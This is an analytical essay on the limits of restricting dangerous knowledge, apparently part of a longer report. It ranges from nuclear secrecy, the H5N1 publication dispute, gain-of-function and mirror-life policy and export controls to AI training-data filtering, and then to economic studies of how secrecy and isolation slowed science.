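Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to convert its Fordow enrichment plant into a nuclear, physics and technology centre, and not to enrich uranium or keep any nuclear material there for 15 years. The plant is inside a mountain near the city of Qom, and Iran disclosed it in 2009 after Western intelligence services had discovered it.

Iran could keep 1,044 of the roughly 2,700 centrifuges at the site, arranged in six linked groups called cascades. With Russian help, it would adapt two cascades to separate stable isotopes, the non-radioactive forms of elements, for use in medicine and industry. The other four would stand idle. By January 2016 inspectors had confirmed that Iran had removed the surplus centrifuges and the uranium.

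The isotope work had made only slow progress when the United States left the deal in May 2018. In November 2019 Iran resumed enriching uranium at Fordow, within a week of announcing that it would. The Russian company adapting the cascades suspended its work the next month, saying uranium enrichment and isotope production could not take place in the same room. In January 2021 Iran started enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow, as its parliament had required after the killing of Fakhrizadeh. It reached 60 per cent there in late 2022, not far below the 90 per cent typical of weapons. The United States bombed the site in June 2025.

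Fordow was easy to convert back because so much of it had stayed in place. But Iran would probably have refused to close the plant altogether, and the compromise stopped enrichment there for almost four years. The case provides little evidence about whether isotope work preserves enrichment skills, because the deal also let Iran continue enriching uranium at another site, Natanz, which would have kept its engineers in practice whatever happened at Fordow.

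### Close work, distant work and contact

Redirection programmes can fill jobs more easily when the work is close to a scientist's old field, but that work also keeps weapons skills fresh. More distant work lets the skills fade but appeals to fewer scientists and employers. For example, a centrifuge engineer would probably rather separate medical isotopes than sell insurance, but after ten years of separating isotopes, the engineer would be far more useful to an enrichment programme than after ten years of selling insurance.

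If the Iraqi comparison is a good guide, a funder could reduce the problem by offering work in the same subject that leaves out the steps most specific to weapons. A missile engineer might work on engine materials without building or launching a rocket. A funder could also spread a former weapons team across several institutes, which would make it harder to reassemble. Both measures have drawbacks for scientists, who value their colleagues and like to see a project through to the end.

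Supporters of close work reasonably reply that it brings contact with outsiders. Foreign scientists who collaborate with a former weapons laboratory meet its staff, see its equipment and may notice if people or materials disappear. A former weapons scientist in an unrelated company has no such visitors. Miller's figures give this argument some support. American intelligence was much less likely to underestimate a country's weapons programme when the country also had a civilian one, but more likely to overestimate it, so greater visibility may produce false alarms as well as warnings.

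Contact also helps only as long as it continues. In Iraq, UN monitoring made it risky to misuse civilian biological plants, and missile work sped up after the inspectors left. The time available to respond depends on the weapon. If the survey group's estimate for mustard gas was right, a government that keeps its former weapons chemists working in chemistry could have a stockpile within months of expelling the inspectors.

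## Withholding knowledge: secrecy, publication limits and filtered AI training

Redirecting experts achieves little if a weapons programme can get the same knowledge from a journal, a lecture or an AI model, so the sixth premise is that others cannot easily get it elsewhere. Scientists and governments have tried to make this true by not producing dangerous results, not publishing them, not exporting them and not teaching them to AI models. Not producing a result is the most thorough method, because there is then nothing to leak, but it is also the hardest to justify, because nobody knows what the experiment would have shown.

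### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. His colleagues thought that the reaction wouldn't work and that such secrecy was alien to science.

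In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Szilard, who had moved there, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep further work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean preparing for it.

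On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was working on fission. He explained that if splitting uranium released neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might follow, and physicists should perhaps stop publishing. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about a job for a refugee and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot's team published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

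The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and asked their journal to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

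Joliot cabled back, "my opinion is to publish now". He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If someone else published first, the team might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery, so it no longer seemed to be secret.

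The next French paper, published on 22 April, estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and three German physicists wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

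Szilard's plan would probably have delayed Germany only briefly. German chemists had discovered fission, and the Paris and Columbia groups found the neutrons within weeks of each other. A German group could have repeated the experiment whenever it thought to try.

### The American silence and the Soviet reader

The physicists had more success a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which determined whether carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the result, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. German physicists later made the measurement themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Withholding the result also misled the British, who came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

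In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published an observation that pointed towards plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist, then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which circulated the sensitive ones privately. He said he expected these to be published eventually with their original dates, so that scientists would still get credit for their work. Within a few weeks American fission research had stopped appearing in print, without any government involvement.

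Secrecy seems to have protected a careful measurement better than a general idea. Any good physicist could guess that fission might release neutrons, but carbon's absorption of neutrons was difficult to measure correctly. Even so, the Americans were lucky, because a better German experiment would have given Germany the figure they were withholding.

The lack of publications also pointed to secret work. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume nuclear research. Flerov had also helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and no American responded to the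 discovery in print. A Soviet account, quoted at second hand by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books, describes that lack of response as one of the things that convinced the Soviets.

The missing articles were probably not decisive. Another Soviet physicist, V.A. Maslov, had already urged the defence commissar in February 1941 to organise military work on atomic energy (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). Soviet spies were also at work. State security chief Boris Merkulov wrote in a secret report that important information about the American project had arrived in 1942 and 1943 (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). The Soviet government therefore had its own scientists' ideas and stolen documents as well as Flerov's clue.

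### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance. He had worked it out himself by reading published sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing scientists. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, a principle lawyers call "born secret".

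In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred The Progressive magazine from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. American courts almost never block publication in advance. Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine argued that Morland had only compiled public information.

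The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found a report with sensitive design information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had mistakenly put it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then described similar ideas in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

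Foreign governments probably learned more from the lawsuit than they would have from the article alone. Morland could not test his theory, and readers had little reason to trust him until the government went to court to suppress the article. Many cleared scientists had known the basic idea of the hydrogen bomb for more than 25 years, and parts of it had appeared in encyclopaedias, whereas only a handful of people knew the carbon measurement. A country that had the article would still have needed an ordinary atomic bomb first, and engineers who could go further.

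### The H5N1 influenza papers

Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

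In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the teams' conclusions without the methods. It wanted the full details shared privately with researchers and health officials who had a legitimate need for them. Supporters feared that someone would copy the experiments or that a less careful laboratory would have an accident. Opponents argued that health officials needed to know which changes to look for in wild viruses.

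The compromise failed partly because nobody had a system for deciding who qualified for the full papers or for keeping the details within that group. In February 2012 participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favoured full publication. In March the advisory board read revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within about three months.

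The Dutch government also applied export controls to Fouchier's paper, requiring him to get a licence before sending it to an American journal. He obtained one under protest in April 2012, and his employer went to court, arguing that the law exempts basic research. A district court ruled for the government in 2013. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, leaving open whether the exemption applied.

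By the time the board intervened, Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The pause was the only measure in the dispute that could have prevented new dangerous results.

### American policy on pathogen research in 2026

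American policy has since moved towards stopping such experiments before they begin. In July the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier rules, which dated from 2012 to 2024, with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers experiments that are intended to produce any of seven outcomes, do produce one, or carry a serious risk of producing one, if the result could badly harm society. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or more resistant to medicines, and recreating an extinct agent.

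Research that only might produce such an outcome can still receive funding if an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. Scientists must assess every proposal themselves and halt work if it develops in an unexpected way. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy describes its approach as a shift from listing agents to assessing risk. Like the general-purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, this approach can cover an agent that nobody has thought to list, but it leaves more to judgement.

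Critics object mainly to this vagueness. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Of 40 projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions were to last until agencies issued guidance and set up the new reviews. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an American Society for Microbiology official argues that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps treat disease.

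The ban has large gaps. It does not apply to privately funded work, and the government says extending it to such work would require new legislation. It cannot bind laboratories abroad. It also exempts purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. If the experiments are as valuable as their defenders believe, or as tempting as their critics believe, someone outside the American system may well do them.

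The policy could also obstruct efforts to redirect weapons scientists. It bars federal funding for life sciences research in any "country of concern", so without an exception, grants like those for former Soviet biological weapons scientists would now be impossible there.

### Research given up in advance

Biologists have twice tried to give up a whole line of research before anyone was hurt. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape. Researchers seem to have observed the pause almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. American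 officials relaxed their version within a few years as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

The pause worked because it was short and because nearly everyone who could do the experiments knew everyone else. It addressed the risk of accidents, and the organisers of the Asilomar meeting deliberately left weapons aside. In 1974 the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. The scientists who agreed to the pause had no way of knowing what those in secret programmes were doing.

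Scientists have been trying to prevent the creation of mirror life since December 2024, when 38 of them, from nine countries, published a warning in *Science* and a detailed technical report. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and natural organisms use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that such a bacterium might evade immune systems and natural predators, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. The 38 scientists want nobody to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

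Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, others who support a ban describe themselves as "passionate defenders" of free research. Like Berg's letter, the appeal comes partly from people who are giving something up.

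| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| State of the science | Laboratories already used the method | Nobody can make a mirror cell, and WHO expects this to take at least a decade |
| What scientists would give up | Certain experiments with a very useful method | An organism with few foreseeable benefits |
| Intended length | Until scientists agreed on safety rules | Indefinite, unless new evidence shows it is safe |
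| Status | Ended in 1975 | No binding international ban by mid-2026, but no known projects to create one |

Mirror life is in some ways the easier case. Drug developers want mirror molecules because they last longer in the body, but these can be made chemically, without mirror bacteria. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company exploring mirror proteins, says the molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while the bacteria are the reverse.

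Someone has to decide where research toward mirror cells should stop, and scientists disagree. Some would forbid a mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would need to make its proteins, while others see it as a useful tool that is still far from being alive. Oehm wants a line well short of the final step, because going even slightly past a later line could be disastrous. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that the science diplomacy adviser Gérard Escher argued at a 2026 debate for narrow red lines rather than a sweeping framework. Oehm's and Escher's positions are compatible, since a line can be both narrow and early.

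Experts also disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals and that several common antibiotics should still work. WHO accepts that a few would, but considers the options very limited. Researchers can test both points with individual molecules, without building anything alive, and a British think tank is offering grants for this. Scientists can therefore study much of the risk safely, which is an advantage over most forbidden experiments.

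The appeal has begun to produce rules. The new American policy counts work on mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research and bars federal money for it. The Carnegie Endowment has proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. Others have suggested a global moratorium, a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, or limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell. Some of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health that self-restraint is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined person once the technology existed.

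By publishing their warning, the scientists also told the whole world that mirror bacteria might make a terrible weapon. That was probably worth doing, because the idea was decades old, no group is known to be close to making the bacteria, and funders cannot refuse to support work that they do not know is dangerous. Szilard complained in 1935 that people would think it premature to act until it was too late, but scientists have at least started debating mirror bacteria before anyone has created them.

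### Teaching and advice as exports

Governments also restrict who may learn existing knowledge. Lawyers call exports without a physical shipment, such as emailing a design or training a visiting engineer, "intangible transfers". Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get clearance before they start. A 2016 UN Security Council resolution requires states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans in fields that could help their country's nuclear and missile programmes, including advanced physics and aerospace engineering.

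Prosecutors can enforce these rules when there is a paper trail. John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, had a US Air Force contract to develop plasma technology for drones. The contract specified what was controlled, and the university knew who his students were. Roth let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with the controlled data, although university officials had warned him that this broke the rules. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

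Most teaching leaves no such evidence, because nobody records every conversation in a laboratory. Universities also depend on the exemption for basic research, so a supervisor may have to decide during a conversation whether a suggestion about someone's experiment still qualifies. The Norwegian microscope case and the dispute over Fouchier's paper suggest that courts also find this difficult, even with months to decide.

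Officials also have to guess what a student will do years later. A. Q. Khan studied metallurgy in Europe in the 1960s and joined a Dutch company that worked on centrifuges in 1972. He offered his services to Pakistan's government only after India's nuclear test in 1974. If an interviewer had asked Khan about his intentions while he was a student, the interviewer would probably have learned nothing useful.

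The alternative, excluding people by nationality, is easier to enforce but much less precise. In 2012 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against regulations that had kept Iranians out of certain nuclear courses and facilities, because the government had not justified treating a whole nationality this way. Broad exclusions also turn away people who might have settled abroad. They work best against countries with few teachers of their own and few friendly countries willing to train their students, so they suit North Korea better than China.

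### What a filtered AI model fails to learn

An AI model can pass on explicit knowledge without a teacher, and novices using one have done much better on written biology tasks. Developers can train a finished model to refuse dangerous questions, but the model still contains the knowledge. Training-data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it. Filtering matters most when developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because they cannot recall downloaded copies.

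O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public test of data filtering on language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological words, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

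O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Many of the answers were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest one scored 46 per cent, so the team also made harder versions. When a model could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects and common-sense reasoning, the filtered models performed about as well as an unfiltered one. But the questions measure factual recall, and a model that fails them might still help with parts of a weapons project that require no special biology.

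O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false information by having another AI rewrite biology papers with errors and adding these to the training data. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and sometimes the models even scored higher on the biology questions. One possible reason is that the false papers still taught the models what answers in biology tend to look like.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), by Rathi and Radford, describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and found that filtering had a larger effect as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging because a filter that worked only on small models would soon be useless.

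Specialised biology models raise a separate problem because they learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, and developers usually publish their weights. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known examples, left many viruses out of the training data as a precaution. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

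One test was to predict how mutations change what a protein does. Larger unfiltered models did better than smaller ones on viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36 per cent of that improvement (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), but 99 per cent of the improvement on other proteins. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the family that includes influenza barely changed. Filtering seems to reduce performance most where an unfiltered model would have done well.

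| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | What was removed | Effect on that subject | Effect on other subjects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Documents with biological terms linked to weapons | Down to chance on the harder questions | None observed | Over ten times that of safeguards added after training |
| *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* | 1.8 billion | Medical tokens | Lower, especially in larger models | Small | Much greater than that of safeguards added after training |
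| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Moderately lower | Almost none | Low |

People who have a model's weights can weaken the limits that filtering creates, sometimes with modest resources. Filtering is therefore better at keeping a model from helping a casual user than at stopping a competent group. It also doesn't remove the original papers from libraries or prevent another developer from training a model on them.

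Filtering training data does little harm to a model's performance in other subjects, but it may also remove predictions about viruses that a vaccine designer wants. Because the filtering happens before anyone uses the model, it restricts the vaccine designer as much as someone designing a weapon.

### Managed access to data and tools

Managed access means releasing sensitive data or tools only to vetted users. It is meant to avoid the choice between publishing to everyone and withholding from everyone, a choice the advisory board could not resolve in the H5N1 dispute.

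Biologists already have some experience with restricting access. Only two laboratories may keep the smallpox virus, and WHO rules limit how much of its DNA any other laboratory may hold. GISAID, the main database for influenza sequences, requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. GISAID controls access to data, while the other measures control physical material. Scientists published the smallpox genome in the 1990s, so the smallpox rules now restrict the virus and its DNA but not the genetic sequence.

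Developers can also remove dangerous knowledge from an AI model after training on it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that confines the knowledge to chosen parameters, which the developer then deletes. When the target was the biology in Wikipedia, this method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing that knowledge and keeping the rest. It was also less affected by mislabeled documents, which are unavoidable when billions of documents need labels. However, it makes training less efficient.

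*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters that have a separate module for each dual-use subject. Text on a subject trains mainly that subject's module. The developer can then offer the public a version without the virology module and give the full version to a vaccine laboratory. The reduced version performed much like a filtered model when every document was labelled, and it lost the unwanted abilities far more reliably than a filtered model when only some were. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a filtered model can consult a restricted library when working for a trusted user.

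Both arrangements require the developer to keep control of the full version. If someone steals or publishes it, vetting no longer limits who can use it. A vetted user can also be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died before any trial.

Vetting could also hinder redirection. A former biological weapons scientist who now designs vaccines clearly needs restricted data on viruses, but has a background that would alarm almost any reviewer. Refusing access to everyone with such a past would close off some of the best civilian jobs for these scientists, while granting it would mean relying on the kind of background checks that American auditors found so weak in the programmes for Soviet scientists. A sensible compromise might be to give access through an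 institution that records what its staff look up, although these records would not show what they remember.

### How each kind of restriction fails

| Act | Independent discovery | Leaks | The secrecy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not producing a result | Ends the protection as soon as one other group does the work | Can spread the idea, but there is no result to steal | The appeal for restraint advertises the danger |
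| Not publishing it | Buys time, and more for a difficult measurement than for a general idea | Spies, conference talks and misplaced reports can reveal it | Missing articles or a lawsuit can confirm that it matters |
| Not exporting it | Fails against a state that can train its own experts | One teacher, student or document may be enough | Public control lists show what governments consider important |
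| Not teaching it to an AI model | Another developer can train on the same text | The original papers are still available, and a stolen full version spreads like any other file | A published filter shows what its makers consider dangerous |

The sixth premise is therefore true mostly for a limited time and against opponents with limited means. Large states with good scientists can usually repeat a discovery, and they also have spies. Secrecy can still delay them if the missing piece is as hard to measure as the carbon figure was in 1940. A small state or a terrorist group has fewer ways to repeat the work, so restriction can delay it for longer, unless the result is already in print.

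Knowledge is hardest to keep secret when many people need it for their ordinary work. Physicists could keep a secret in 1940 because only a few dozen people and a handful of journals had to cooperate. Thousands of biologists use methods relevant to pathogens and publish to keep their jobs, so these methods could hardly be kept secret.

Redirection also becomes harder as knowledge spreads, because a funder can find and employ a few dozen specialists much more easily than several thousand. Where knowledge is both widespread and sufficient to make a weapon, neither withholding it nor redirecting experts offers much protection. Governments then have to control physical materials, such as enriched uranium, smallpox virus and DNA made to order.

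## Does restriction protect innovation or only slow it?

A restriction can keep knowledge out of a weapons programme and still do more harm than good, because it also keeps the knowledge from people who would have used it peacefully. The seventh premise is that useful science can withstand this harm. Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work satisfies the premise fairly easily, since the grants were small and the Soros grants even raised their recipients' scientific output. The harm from restriction is larger and more disputed. Its defenders argue that limits protect innovation in the long run, while its critics argue that they only slow it.

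### Two arguments about innovation

The argument that restriction protects innovation has roughly four premises:

1. Some research could cause a disaster, through an accident or misuse.
2. A disaster would set back the whole field, because governments and the public would turn against it.
3. Limits make a disaster less likely and help the public to trust the research that continues.
4. Scientists who cannot use a dangerous method will find a safer one or work on defences.

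A disaster can set a field back. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators halted the university's gene therapy trials, and the field struggled for years to attract money. Regulators concluded that the researchers had broken some existing rules, so the case supports enforcing limits more than adding new ones.

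It is less clear that limits earn public trust. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 and then agreed on safety rules, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, still imposed its own moratorium on some of this work at Harvard and MIT. The scientists' caution may have reassured people elsewhere, but it had also given the council reason to worry.

Stem cell research produced a substitute that avoided a moral objection. Many people oppose using human embryonic stem cells because obtaining them destroys embryos. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells without using embryos, and did the same with human cells the next year. Supporters of limits took this as proof that restrictions could push science towards a better method. Yamanaka did want to avoid using embryos, but his work drew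 on years of research with embryonic stem cells, so a ban on all such research might have prevented the alternative too.

The opposing argument, that restriction only slows science, also has about four premises:

1. Rivals will discover or steal the knowledge anyway, so limits prevent little harm.
2. Talented scientists will leave for countries or fields with fewer limits.
3. People who build defences will lose the knowledge too.
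4. Science will not make up the lost work later.

Economists have tested these claims about slower science much more thoroughly than the claims about disasters, because papers and patents are easier to count than disasters that never happened. When a restriction reduces output, the missing work may be lost, delayed until the restriction ends, or moved to other people, places or subjects. Delay usually does the least harm. Work that moves may do the world no harm, but it defeats the restriction's purpose if it moves to a rival's laboratories.

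### Delays and detours

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered about 11,200 patent applications into secrecy, roughly one in 25. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share was between a quarter and a third at the height of the war. Inventors who disclosed a secret invention risked two years in prison, and they had no right of appeal. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

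In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to secrecy to measure how much it had hindered later invention. Gross compared inventions that had stayed secret for different lengths of time, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy and a simple comparison with ordinary patents would have been misleading. An application from 1940 could remain sealed for five years, but one from early 1945 for only a few months. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those filed in 1940 to be cited by a later patent. The gap appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years after the secret ones, then faded. Other inventors therefore built on the sealed inventions later, rather than not at all.

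Sales show a similar delay. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. In 1944 and 1946, the catalogues included about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from secret patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Firms that received secrecy orders changed direction for much longer. Those with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government contracts accounted for most of it. The firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks this less likely because large firms should then have reacted more strongly. So the firms' inventive work mostly moved to other fields,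 and some of it was probably lost when small firms gave up. The government had discouraged private inventors from working in some of the fields that mattered most to the war.

The secrecy seems to have worked. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in other patents and in books until 1945. Because this test covers only printed text, it suggests that the orders kept inventions from the public but can't show whether they kept them from German or Soviet spies. Gross also could not trace some early follow-on work, because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947.

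American stem cell policy was a much milder restriction, and it too mainly caused a delay. In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study newer ones. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted later papers that cited 16 important articles in this field. They used RNA interference, a way of silencing genes, as a comparison because American scientists had also pioneered it in 1998 and the policy did not affect it.

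American stem cell output, relative to the rest of the world, was 59 per cent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29 per cent lower from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, Furman and colleagues could no longer detect a gap. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, and papers with foreign co-authors were less affected than purely American ones. Leading laboratories apparently found other funding, while some scientists worked with partners in countries with looser rules. American research was therefore delayed by a few years, and some of it moved to richer universities and foreign partners.

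This method would miss any entirely new line of research that did not cite the 16 articles. The policy also limited only federal money, so scientists could get round it with other funding, and most of those affected disagreed with it and so had a reason to. Doing so helped their research, but a laboratory that gets round a security restriction in the same way may defeat the restriction's purpose.

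### Losing contact with other countries

Cutting scientists off from foreign colleagues has done more lasting damage. When the First World War began in 1914, scientists on the two sides lost access to one another's conferences, and journals arrived very late. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their colleagues from Germany and its allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The share of citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists had not seen the new work, not that they refused to cite it.

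American biochemists relied heavily on German work, while American biologists relied mainly on work from the United States and Britain. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists'. Access to the very best research mattered most. Scientists who lost access to the top 1 per cent of research suffered about twice the decline of those who lost access to the top 3 per cent. By 1930, after the boycott had ended, the affected scientists' relative output had still not recovered.

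The war could have reduced output in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis without chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons, and the result held. They also found from obituaries that the affected scientists had not died at a higher rate. Their method compares groups of scientists, so it cannot measure the total loss to science, but this is the clearest case of output that was lost rather than delayed. The break was far broader than a typical security restriction, since it covered every subject from botany to physics.

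American policy towards China has been much milder, but it has also affected many fields. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese income or affiliations. The department ended the initiative in 2022.

In *Scientific Isolation?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese researchers who had often worked with Americans to others who had often worked with Europeans. After 2018, the researchers with American partners received 6 per cent fewer citations a year and published about 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals. By a rough calculation, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in such journals in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. But China's total output of papers was only about 4 per cent lower than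 it would have been, and kept growing.

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found little or no decline among researchers in China who had previously relied on American science. This is compatible with the findings of Aghion and colleagues, who studied people who had written papers with Americans, because Flynn, Glennon and colleagues studied people who had cited American papers. Chinese scientists can still read American papers after their American co-authors stop working with them.

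The United States lost output and people too. Flynn and colleagues report that after 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to start a doctorate there, and many chose other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Much of this was probably a reaction to hostility rather than to formal rules, because the changes began before the main policies and extended to people with no professional ties to China. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Flynn and colleagues inferred ethnicity from names and took career histories from a website where academics choose whether to post them.

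Surveys point in the same direction. The American Physical Society's *US approach to research security threatens scientific enterprise, says new report* (2021) found that nearly one in five of its US professional members had chosen or been told to withdraw from activities with foreign colleagues because of security rules. At least 45 per cent of early-career physicists from abroad who knew about the policies said these made them less likely to stay. The society campaigns for open science, and people who say they may leave do not always do so, but the career histories suggest that some did.

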